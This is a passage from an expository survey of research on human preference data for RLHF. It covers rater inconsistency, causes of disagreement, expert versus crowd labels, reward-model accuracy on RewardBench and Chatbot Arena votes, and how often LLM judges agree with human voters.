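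Abercrombie and colleagues studied only 16 people, and chose texts because earlier raters had disagreed about them. Raters who remembered their first answers would look more stable than they are.

Abercrombie and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to use the two kinds of agreement to classify individual texts. They expected a text to be subjective if raters disagreed with each other but repeated their own answers, and ambiguous or difficult if raters also contradicted themselves. But when two researchers labelled each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their labels had no significant relation to the agreement rates. The two researchers also had trouble agreeing with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

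Researchers seldom collect good data on how consistent raters are with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported this consistency. Most of the papers that made the timing clear had raters judge the same items again within a single session, when they may remember their earlier answers.

Over longer periods, a rater's standards can drift. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person scored the same images twice, six months apart, and the two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54. The researchers thought this person had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility of similar shifts within a rating session. A predictor could anticipate such changes only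 with a record of when and under what conditions each vote took place.

### Votes without a prior preference

Ghafouri and colleagues offer a more radical explanation for inconsistency, which is that some raters had no preference until they were asked for one. RLHF assumes that people have preferences about answers and that the rating task captures them. Survey research gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that the same people, asked the same political questions months apart, often gave nearly unrelated answers. Psychologists later found that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For instance, they may choose A over B and then give B the higher score.

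Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types:

- A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference comes together during the rating and may change with the context.
- A measurement artifact results from a confusing task or a careless reading.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's tastes or values, though it may still be weak.

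They accept that variable choices can carry information. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a model can reasonably learn it. But they object to treating every inconsistency this way, because a non-attitude contains no preference to learn, and a vote that follows the wording of a question is evidence about the wording. They also point out that consistent raters may not mean the same thing. One person may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive".

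Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 pairs of near-identical items in PRISM that the same person had scored twice. In 136 of them, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. They then narrowed these to 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

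These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample includes only the 44 cases whose scores differed. The classification also relies on a judgment about what the rater was thinking, and a bored rater could score a greeting at random too. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the content and wording. This suggests that inattention isn't the whole explanation, but a person can pass a check and still hurry through a greeting. The responses apparently weren't matched on the earlier conversation either, and "You're welcome" may deserve a lower score after bad advice.

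The second dataset, PluriHarms, asks people to score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may not reflect the raters' judgment, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 will look consistent whatever they think of each prompt.

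Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choice. Fifty crowdworkers compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on the next page. On one trial in five, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to object in 91% of the 200 swapped trials. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

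The result is weaker evidence of unstable preferences than the repeated votes are. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to notice the swap from memory, and a person can forget which text they picked and still pick it again. Some of the participants' explanations still matched the answer they had actually chosen, and Wu also found that 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

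### Lasting differences in taste

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2024) argues that most dissent among raters reflects what individual people like, although standard practice in reward modelling at the time was to treat dissenting votes as noise. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, not counting cases where every rater's preference was slight. The HelpSteer2 figure includes comparisons that the original public release had dropped for high disagreement, so that release would have been an easier test for a predictor.

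The researchers read 100 disputed examples from each dataset to develop a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new examples from each dataset. An example could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
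| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or made-up content in an answer | 14% | 24% |

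The list is still a useful guide to what people disagree about, though its percentages describe the models and prompts of that period. It is less convincing on why they disagree, because Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the raters or having them vote again. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the causes, with kappas just under 0.6. A large difference in length between two answers may well explain a split vote, but it doesn't show that any rater would favour short answers next week.

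There is direct evidence that raters differ in stable ways on other kinds of rating. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people judged how someone would appraise various emotional situations, and the researchers measured how each person departed from the consensus. The departures on one half of a person's items correlated at 0.66 with those on the other half, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the raters' identities. Some of this consistency may come from habits in using a rating scale rather than differences in values. Either way, a model could use the pattern in some of a person's ratings to predict others.

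### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

If tastes differ with background, hiring different raters could change the labels. *Whose Gold?*, an August 2026 preprint by independent researcher Anik Jha, tests this on MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so about half the dataset has no expert majority unless a rule breaks the ties.

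Jha avoided that problem by using only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of them. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and on 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner. On 246 similar items from MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and outside experts gave different verdicts on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

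Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because restricting the sample to unanimous groups favours easy items, but with only two people per group, much of the difference could arise by chance. If we draw two pairs of raters from the single pool in the earlier example, which splits 90–10 on half the comparisons and 60–40 on the other half, and keep only the comparisons where each pair is unanimous, the pairs choose opposite winners 14% of the time. That is more than Jha found between experts and crowdworkers. The preprint doesn't report the test needed to isolate the effect of expertise, which is to shuffle the four raters between the groups and see how far the reversals fall.

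The win rates are better evidence of a real difference. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. With about 3,500 comparisons per model, sampling noise would probably cause shifts of a point or less.

The ranking of the six models was identical under both groups, on both datasets. Jha argues that this is only weakly reassuring, because most of the models were far enough apart to keep their places. Two of them were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed places 28% of the time. For models spread evenly over the same range, the estimated chance of at least one change is 86% with ten models and almost 100% with twenty. This extrapolation assumes that the shifts are independent and roughly normally distributed, and six models provide little evidence for those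 assumptions.

Jha also ran three open-weight LLM judges, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on 2,500 comparisons each. On comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict in both answer orders, all three agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. On Jha's main measure, which was chosen in advance and uses all the comparisons, the gaps were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three were statistically indistinguishable from zero. An earlier run of one judge on half as many comparisons also showed no clear gap.

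The cause is unclear. If the experts' labels were noisier, any judge would match them less often, and the gap should be widest for the most consistent judge. Jha found the opposite and withdrew that explanation, although three judges is a small sample. The judges may have learned crowd preferences in training, but Jha couldn't check this.

Presentation affected the judges far more than the choice of raters did. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of comparisons. In a separate test on 500 items, Jha used the same prompt and settings but changed the output format from a structured JSON object to a single bare token. The judge gave the same verdict in both formats on 47.2% of items. Among the changed verdicts, 146 moved from A to B and three from B to A. Supplying the JSON structure in advance and taking the judge's next token as its verdict raised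 agreement with the original verdicts to 94.6%, so removing that structure seems to have caused most of the change.

### When more than one rating is correct

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the toxicity study described earlier, uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where an item has more than one defensible rating. This can happen when the item lacks context or when a term like "toxic" has no precise definition. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater would accept more than one rating without changing their mind.

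Forcing a choice hides this information. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic and 60% call it not toxic. Let $\beta$ be the share of the second group who would also have accepted "toxic" if the form had allowed several answers. The share of all raters who find "toxic" acceptable is then

$$0.4+0.6\beta.$$

The share of raters who would accept the comment as toxic is 40% with $\beta=0$ and 58% with $\beta=0.3$. The recorded votes are identical in both cases, but a moderator who removes comments that at least half of raters would accept as toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from forced choices which case applies unless raters have instructions for what to do when several ratings fit.

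The same problem can make a good judge score badly. A judge and a group of raters may agree that both verdicts are reasonable but choose differently between them, and the usual agreement score counts this as an error. To see how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues gave eight commercial models 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each model ten times per item to pick one rating, and ten times to pick every rating that could reasonably apply. The models differed widely in how they chose between reasonable ratings. For the fluency of summaries, the estimated $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 for one model to 0.53 for another.

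On the toxicity task, when the researchers scored the eight judges against forced choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When they scored the judges against sets of acceptable answers, Mistral Small ranked first. Claude's decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with the human decisions than Mistral Small's. These models are old now, but the mechanism doesn't depend on which models are compared.

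The datasets contained only forced choices, in which raters gave a single answer, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human answer sets by trying different values of $\beta$, which they held constant across all the items in a task. The results show how wrong the usual validation could be if people resolve indeterminacy in these ways, but not how often people do so. When the simulated $\beta$ was below about 0.2 to 0.3, comparing the judge's full distribution of verdicts with the raters' distribution worked nearly as well as using answer sets.

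For preference comparisons, the simplest remedy is to offer a tie option and clearly instruct raters to use it when either answer could reasonably win. Raters can then mark a tie, which a model might predict from the text, instead of making an arbitrary choice that no model could predict. For existing forced-choice data, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample and using that sample to estimate $\beta$. In their simulations, 100 items were enough to pick judges almost as well as with complete answer sets.

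## How accurately reward models predict held-out human comparisons

Reward models learn from records of which answer won a vote, without the voters' reasons. On one large public set of human votes, their published accuracies range from 52% to 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the same models score above 90% on tests whose designers decided in advance which answer was better, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing where the labels came from.

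### How votes become scores

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number for the whole answer. Suppose a half-trained model gives the long answer about necklaces a score of 2.1 and the short answer 0.9. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap, which is 1.2:

$$P(\text{long preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.2}}=\frac{1}{1.30}\approx0.77.$$

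Training reduces the log loss, which is $-\ln P$ for a vote to which the model gave probability $P$. The loss is 0.26 if the next rater chooses the long answer and 1.46 if the rater chooses the short one. A vote for the long answer widens the score gap in proportion to $1-0.77=0.23$, and a vote for the short answer narrows it in proportion to 0.77. These changes cancel out when the long answer wins 77% of the votes. If it wins only 60%, as in the 3–2 vote, the gap shrinks to $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$.

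Most training comparisons have a single vote, which can't show a 60–40 split in people's preferences. A reward model can still learn to predict such a split because votes on thousands of similar pairs adjust the same parameters.

When a model gives each answer a single score, its predictions for different pairs constrain each other. If it predicts that 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, it must also predict that 84% prefer A to C, because the gaps between scores add up. Real votes don't have to follow this rule. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which presents a series of reward models from the company Skywork AI, that preferences can even be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They expect this to happen mostly with near ties and subjective tasks, and they keep the formula as an approximation.

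The standard loss also does not account for how strongly a rater preferred the winner. For its 2023 model Llama 2, Meta tried subtracting a margin from the gap. The margin was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a gap of 1.2 and a margin of 3, the loss is the same as if the model had given the vote a probability of only 14%, and the push to widen the gap grows from 0.23 to 0.86. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose such margins by intuition. Their method estimates from the data how large a gap corresponds to each level of preference.

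The model predicts the strength of a preference only roughly. On 448 held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2, using a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", it picked the exact level 29.7% of the time, compared with 14% for uniform guessing. It came within one level 72.5% of the time. The paper's introduction puts within-one-level accuracy at about 85%, but that figure comes from validation data, not the test set.

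Accuracy on unseen pairs discards all this detail, because a gap of 0.01 counts the same as a gap of 5.

### The older test sets

Before RewardBench (2024), researchers mostly tested reward models on data from earlier RLHF projects. RewardBench evaluates models on four of these test sets: 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, 221 from a smaller Anthropic set on helpful, honest and harmless answers, 1,741 from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and 9,000 from OpenAI's summarization data. Its average weights the four sets equally, so the 221 comparisons in the smallest set count as much as the 9,000 in the largest.

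The dedicated reward models in the top 20 had average accuracies between 71.4% and 75.3%. As explained earlier, the agreement rates often quoted for such data (63% and 72.6%) don't show whether these accuracies are near the highest achievable.

Chat models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) did far worse. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One can still extract a score from the result by comparing how probable an answer is under the trained model $\pi$ and under the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

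$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on the prompt}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\beta$ a constant that sets the scale. The last term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. On the older test sets, the answer people preferred had the higher implied score only 48 to 56% of the time, although the same models scored between 82% and 98% on RewardBench's Chat section. Learning to produce answers that people like evidently didn't enable these models to usefully predict which of two other answers people would choose.

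### Sixteen thousand votes from Chatbot Arena

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The benchmark has 16,038 of these comparisons from 6,120 people, with answers from 20 models of 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose models that had already gone through RLHF because they expected the answers to be harder for reward models to tell apart.

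The table lists some of their results. Its last column is the rank correlation between the predictor's and the voters' orderings of the 20 models.

| Predictor | All votes | Votes for the shorter answer | Ranking of the 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble of LLM judges | 68.6% | 55.3% | 0.97 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 0.93 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 39.2% | 0.81 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 54.7% | 0.88 |
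| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 45.8% | 0.76 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 56.8% | 0.89 |
| A rule that prefers the longer answer | 59.8% | 6.1% | 0.34 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 62.7% | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 54.5% | 0.95 |

These accuracies leave out comparisons that the voter called a tie, which flatters every predictor in the table.

Five of the 13 trained reward models did worse than the rule that picks the longer answer. They may still have learned something useful, because scores on this test depend partly on sharing the voters' taste for length. The rule's score suggests that roughly 40% of votes went to the shorter answer. If so, Starling-RM-34B was right on nearly 80% of the votes for longer answers and on 39% of the others, so much of its accuracy probably came from favouring length. Nemotron did slightly better on votes for shorter answers than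 on votes for longer ones. It predicted votes for shorter answers better than any other predictor but still scored below the length rule overall.

A method can predict single votes less accurately than another and still rank models better. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy on single votes but nearly the best ranking, while the length rule had higher accuracy and by far the worst ranking. Each of the 20 models appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so errors unrelated to which model wrote the answer mostly cancel out in its win rate. The length rule's errors don't cancel, because some models consistently write longer answers than others.

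The second half of the benchmark gives some indirect evidence of how much of the predictors' error was avoidable, which the votes alone can't show. Frick and colleagues had language models answer questions from mathematics, science, coding and other tests, 32 times per question. They then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. Each test's own checks determine which answer is correct, so raters can't disagree and the highest possible accuracy is 100%.

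On these pairs, Athene-RM-70B averaged 69% accuracy, and the eight other leading reward models scored between 56% and 64%. Correctness may matter less to Chatbot Arena voters than it does on a mathematics test. Even so, the reward models of 2024 missed real differences between answers, and they probably missed some of the differences that decided people's votes.

### How a model can score 94% on RewardBench and 57% on votes

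Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8% on RewardBench in Liu and colleagues' tables, among the leading models. Lambert and colleagues built the benchmark's main sections from 2,985 pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason, so these sections don't test whether a model can predict which answer a particular person chose. Part of the Chat section pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and another part pairs answers rated 10 out of 10 with answers rated 1. The coding section pairs working programs with buggy versions. People verified the chosen answers, and Lambert and colleagues write that a good reward model should get such pairs right every time.

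The effect of the labels is easiest to see when the model stays the same. The first two columns of scores come from Lambert and colleagues, and the Arena figures come from Liu and colleagues.

| Reward model | RewardBench, Chat section | Four older test sets | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 99.4% | 74.9% | 63.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 98.0% | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9% | 74.3% | 60.6% |
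| RM-Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 75.3% | 61.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9% | 71.4% | 62.8% |

All five models lose 34 points or more between the first column and the last. A model trained on disputed votes can still score almost perfectly on settled pairs, because random errors affect training and testing differently. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, and a quarter of all votes are then replaced by coin tosses. A's share falls to $0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.5=72.5\%$. A model trained on those votes learns a smaller gap but still ranks A higher, so it gets full marks if the test treats A as the correct answer. It can't score more than 72.5% if the test uses the noisy votes.

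An experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues fits this account. They replaced a quarter of their training labels with random ones, and the resulting model did as well on RewardBench as one trained on clean labels.

The Skywork model scored only 56% on the pairs of correct and incorrect answers in Preference Proxy Evaluations, which also have settled labels, so settled labels don't fully explain its results. How the losing answer was produced seems to matter too. On RewardBench, it often comes from a much weaker model or contains a planted mistake. In the Preference Proxy Evaluations pairs, both answers come from the same model and the mistakes are its own, which is closer to what a reward model has to judge during training.

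Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built on the same base model or fine-tuned on very similar data. Raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to more than 90% did not reliably improve results on other tests. For example, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4% on RewardBench but 52.3% on the Arena votes.

The 56.6% figure is doubtful, because Liu and colleagues got 60.3% when they ran the same Skywork model on the same benchmark. For most of the other reward models that both papers tested, the two results differ by less than half a percentage point, so the way one of the teams ran this model probably affected its score. Liu and colleagues work for the company that made the model, which gives them an interest in the higher figure but also makes them more likely to have run it correctly. Even at 60.3%, the model would barely beat the length rule.

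### Whether accuracy on votes predicts a better chatbot

Frick and colleagues also compared their accuracy figures with the performance of chatbots trained using the reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored all the answers. For each reward model, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one and trained a copy of the chat model on those pairs with DPO. They then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three models without this training, and collected 12,190 votes.

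| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on Arena votes | Arena score of the trained chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (the original chat model) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
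| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

The Arena score is also a Bradley-Terry score, on a larger scale. The best trained model scored 44 points above the worst, which on the usual scale means it would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Training with four of the nine reward models produced chat models no better than the starting model.

Frick and colleagues conclude that accuracy on human votes predicts the outcome of training better than their other measures do, and report correlations of up to about 0.8. A reward model's skill at ranking the 20 models had almost no relation to the outcome, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with it among these top models. This is useful evidence against choosing a reward model by its RewardBench score, but the claim that accuracy predicts the outcome is less certain. Overall accuracy correlates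 with the Arena scores in the table at about 0.71, and with nine reward models the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

Much of the correlation also depends on the two Athene models, which four of the paper's authors helped develop. Among the other seven models, the correlation is only about 0.28. InternLM2's two reward models are only a point apart in accuracy, but the chat models trained with them finished 31 points apart.

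### What scale adds

Language models get steadily better at predicting the next word as developers add data and parameters. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested whether models improve at predicting preferences in the same way. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net upvotes as the winner. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tracked their log loss on separate test sets.

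On tests with planted flaws, such as a factual error or an off-topic answer, the loss fell steadily at every model size. On tests with a checkable answer, the largest model improved throughout, while the smallest did not improve. But on three sets of subjective preferences (the Arena votes, the HelpSteer2 ratings and a set of GPT-4 judgments), the loss soon levelled off or rose at every model size.

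Wang and colleagues suspect that style is the cause. Early in training, their model correctly predicted 82% of the forum pairs in which the longer answer had won and 57% of those in which the shorter one had. As training continued, accuracy held steady when the longer answer had won and rose when the shorter one had, so the model was relying less on length. Arena voters favour longer answers, so a model that stops favouring them will mispredict some of their votes.

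To test this, they let style count separately. If $D$ is the gap between the two answers' scores and $Z$ lists the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text, the adjusted gap is

$$R=\alpha D+\beta\cdot Z,$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ chosen to fit the test votes. After this adjustment the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the Arena votes, which supports the explanation. More training data still didn't help, however. And on HelpSteer2 the adjustment changed very little, although the loss there had stopped improving too, so taste in length and formatting can't be the whole story. Forum users and paid raters may simply want different things. Another possibility is that models were already close to the limit that disagreement among raters sets, but the later results on Arena votes, if they hold up, count against this.

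Accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points with a very large increase in model size and training data. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 7,000 comparisons matched 63.3% of Arena votes. The best model in the paper, which had ten times as many parameters and was trained on 15 million forum pairs and then fine-tuned on about 800,000 further pairs, matched 68.9%. Both figures include the style adjustment, which gives the predictor some information about how much these voters like length, so the 68.9% isn't directly comparable with the judges' 68.6%.

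In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Wang and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange as a whole and another on pairs from its mathematics site alone. The models matched 62.8% and 62.9% of Arena votes, respectively, slightly more than ArmoRM, a reward model built for judging chatbots. People voting on proofs and people voting on chatbot answers seem to share many standards, and reward models may get much of their accuracy from learning those shared standards.

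### Results on the same votes since 2024

Liu and colleagues report much larger gains and attribute them to better labels. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public datasets and trained on the 26 million that passed their checks. In the first stage, people judged a small set of pairs using search engines, code execution and language models, following guidelines written for each pair. Language models then labelled more pairs, with the human judgments as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and looked for new pairs resembling the ones it got wrong. After eight rounds, they filtered the remaining pairs using the best reward model and a second one trained only on human-checked pairs.

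Labels from people who judged pairs from the text alone raised the starting model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while labels from people who checked the answers with guidelines and tools raised it by 3.2 points. But most of the benchmarks in that average have settled answers, and the annotators skipped pairs when they couldn't determine a winner. The gain shows that checked labels help a model recognise answers that hold up to checking. It is weaker evidence about predicting the unaided choices of ordinary users, which only the Arena votes measure.

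The table compares results on those votes. All of them leave out ties.

| Predictor | Accuracy on Arena votes | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that prefers the longer answer | 59.8% | Frick and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, second version | 63.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 64.2% | Liu and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters | 65.3% | Liu and colleagues |
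| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | Frick and colleagues |
| Best ensemble of LLM judges in 2024 | 68.6% | Frick and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion | 69.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 with 8 billion | 70.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion | 77.3% | Liu and colleagues |
| The same with 14 million discarded pairs added back, labels reversed | 79.8% | Liu and colleagues |

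Accuracy has risen by at least a few points. A model with 0.6 billion parameters now predicts slightly more votes correctly than a 70-billion-parameter model did in 2024, and accuracy rises smoothly with model size across most of the new series. The gain is larger on pairs labeled by checking which answer is correct. From INF-ORM to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy rose by 11 points on those pairs and by 6 on the votes.

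There is more reason to doubt the two best results. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3 models trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet Llama scores almost 7 points higher. In the Llama series, going from 1 to 3 billion parameters added 2.5 points, and going from 3 to 8 billion added 8.2. The 8-billion Llama model also scores higher on the other benchmarks, so the cause isn't specific to Arena votes. It could be a real advantage of that base model.

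Leaked test data could also explain the result, since the Arena votes had been public for months and the training pairs came from public datasets. Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a sequence of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. This filter misses very short prompts, so they later searched both prompts and answers for sequences as short as five. A language model screened the matches and found no genuine copies. These checks make simple copying unlikely, but they might not detect a reworded prompt. They also don't show whether the public datasets contained other Chatbot Arena votes, which would be legitimate training data but would train the model on judgments from the same pool of voters.

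If the 79.8% figure is right, the voters disagree less than many people have assumed. By the bound derived earlier, two people who both picked a winner on the same pair would agree at least 68% of the time, and the accuracy ceiling on these votes could not be as low as 70%. The older models' scores in the low 60s would then be due much more to the models' shortcomings than to noise in the votes.

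New votes would be the best test of that. Because leakage is a risk with a fixed set, Frick and colleagues point out that they can repeat their collection at any time. New votes would also show how well reward models predict people's choices between current answers, since every result in the table concerns answers that chatbots wrote in 2023 and 2024.

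## How often LLM judges agree with human raters

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4, acting as a single judge, agreed with 87% of human votes from Chatbot Arena. In a 2024 test on votes from the same website, Frick and colleagues found that the best ensemble of LLM judges agreed with only 68.6%. Both figures exclude votes for a tie. The difference comes from how the tests were set up rather than from a decline in the judges. Zheng and colleagues also excluded every comparison on which GPT-4 failed to commit to a winner, and their chatbots probably differed more in quality. The claim that judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other therefore depends heavily on which comparisons and chatbots a test includes.

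### From prompt to verdict

An LLM judge receives the user's question, two answers labelled A and B, and instructions. In their standard prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the model to choose the answer that better follows the user's request, considering helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The model writes a short comparison and ends with a fixed code for A, B or a tie, so software can find the verdict. A reply without a valid code counts as an error.

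Other prompts change what the model does before it decides. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for LLM judges, describes one that asks for the preferred answer with no explanation, and another that has the model answer the question itself first. Having the model answer first helps most when the question has a correct answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions in both answer orders, 20 verdicts in all. It accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the standard prompt and six times when it had to solve the problem before judging. It accepted a wrong answer three times when the researchers had it solve the problem separately and then gave it that solution. With one question about the price of some books, GPT-4 endorsed an incorrect total of $295 and repeated the faulty addition, although it got the correct total, $280, when asked the question alone.

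A judge can also grade each answer separately, say from 1 to 10, and researchers then compare the grades. This takes fewer judgments when there are many chatbots to rank. With six chatbots, the judge grades six answers per question instead of comparing 15 pairs. But equal grades produce ties.

### How swapping the answers changes the figure

LLM judges are often swayed by the order in which answers are shown. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed each pair of answers to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, and Claude-v1 on 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first on 75%. The test was deliberately hard, since the paired answers were so similar that even people might struggle to choose between them.

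Researchers can deal with position bias by showing each pair once in random order, so that the bias averages out over many comparisons. Zheng and colleagues instead asked the judge for a verdict in both orders, recorded a win only if it chose the same answer both times, and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. An agreement rate that leaves out ties therefore doesn't penalize a judge for contradicting itself on hard comparisons, as their results on about 3,000 Arena votes show. The last two columns below are calculated from their percentages and vote counts.

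| Judge | Agreement, ties included | Agreement, ties left out | Comparisons remaining without ties | Same winner as the voter, out of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% | 55% |
| GPT-4, grading one answer at a time | 60% | 85% | 59% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% | 42% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% | 40% |

Without ties, Claude is only three points behind GPT-4. Yet it named the voter's winner in 40% of all comparisons, against 55% for GPT-4.

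The rule also explains part of the drop from 87% to 68.6%. If GPT-4 got half a point for each tie it called when the voter had picked a winner, it would score between 76% and 87%, depending on how many of the ties that only one of them called were GPT-4's. Harder comparisons probably account for much of the rest. In Zheng and colleagues' data, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% when two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart. Their chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to Dolly-12B, a small early model, whereas Frick and colleagues chose only models trained with RLHF.

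### The MT-Bench comparison between judges and people

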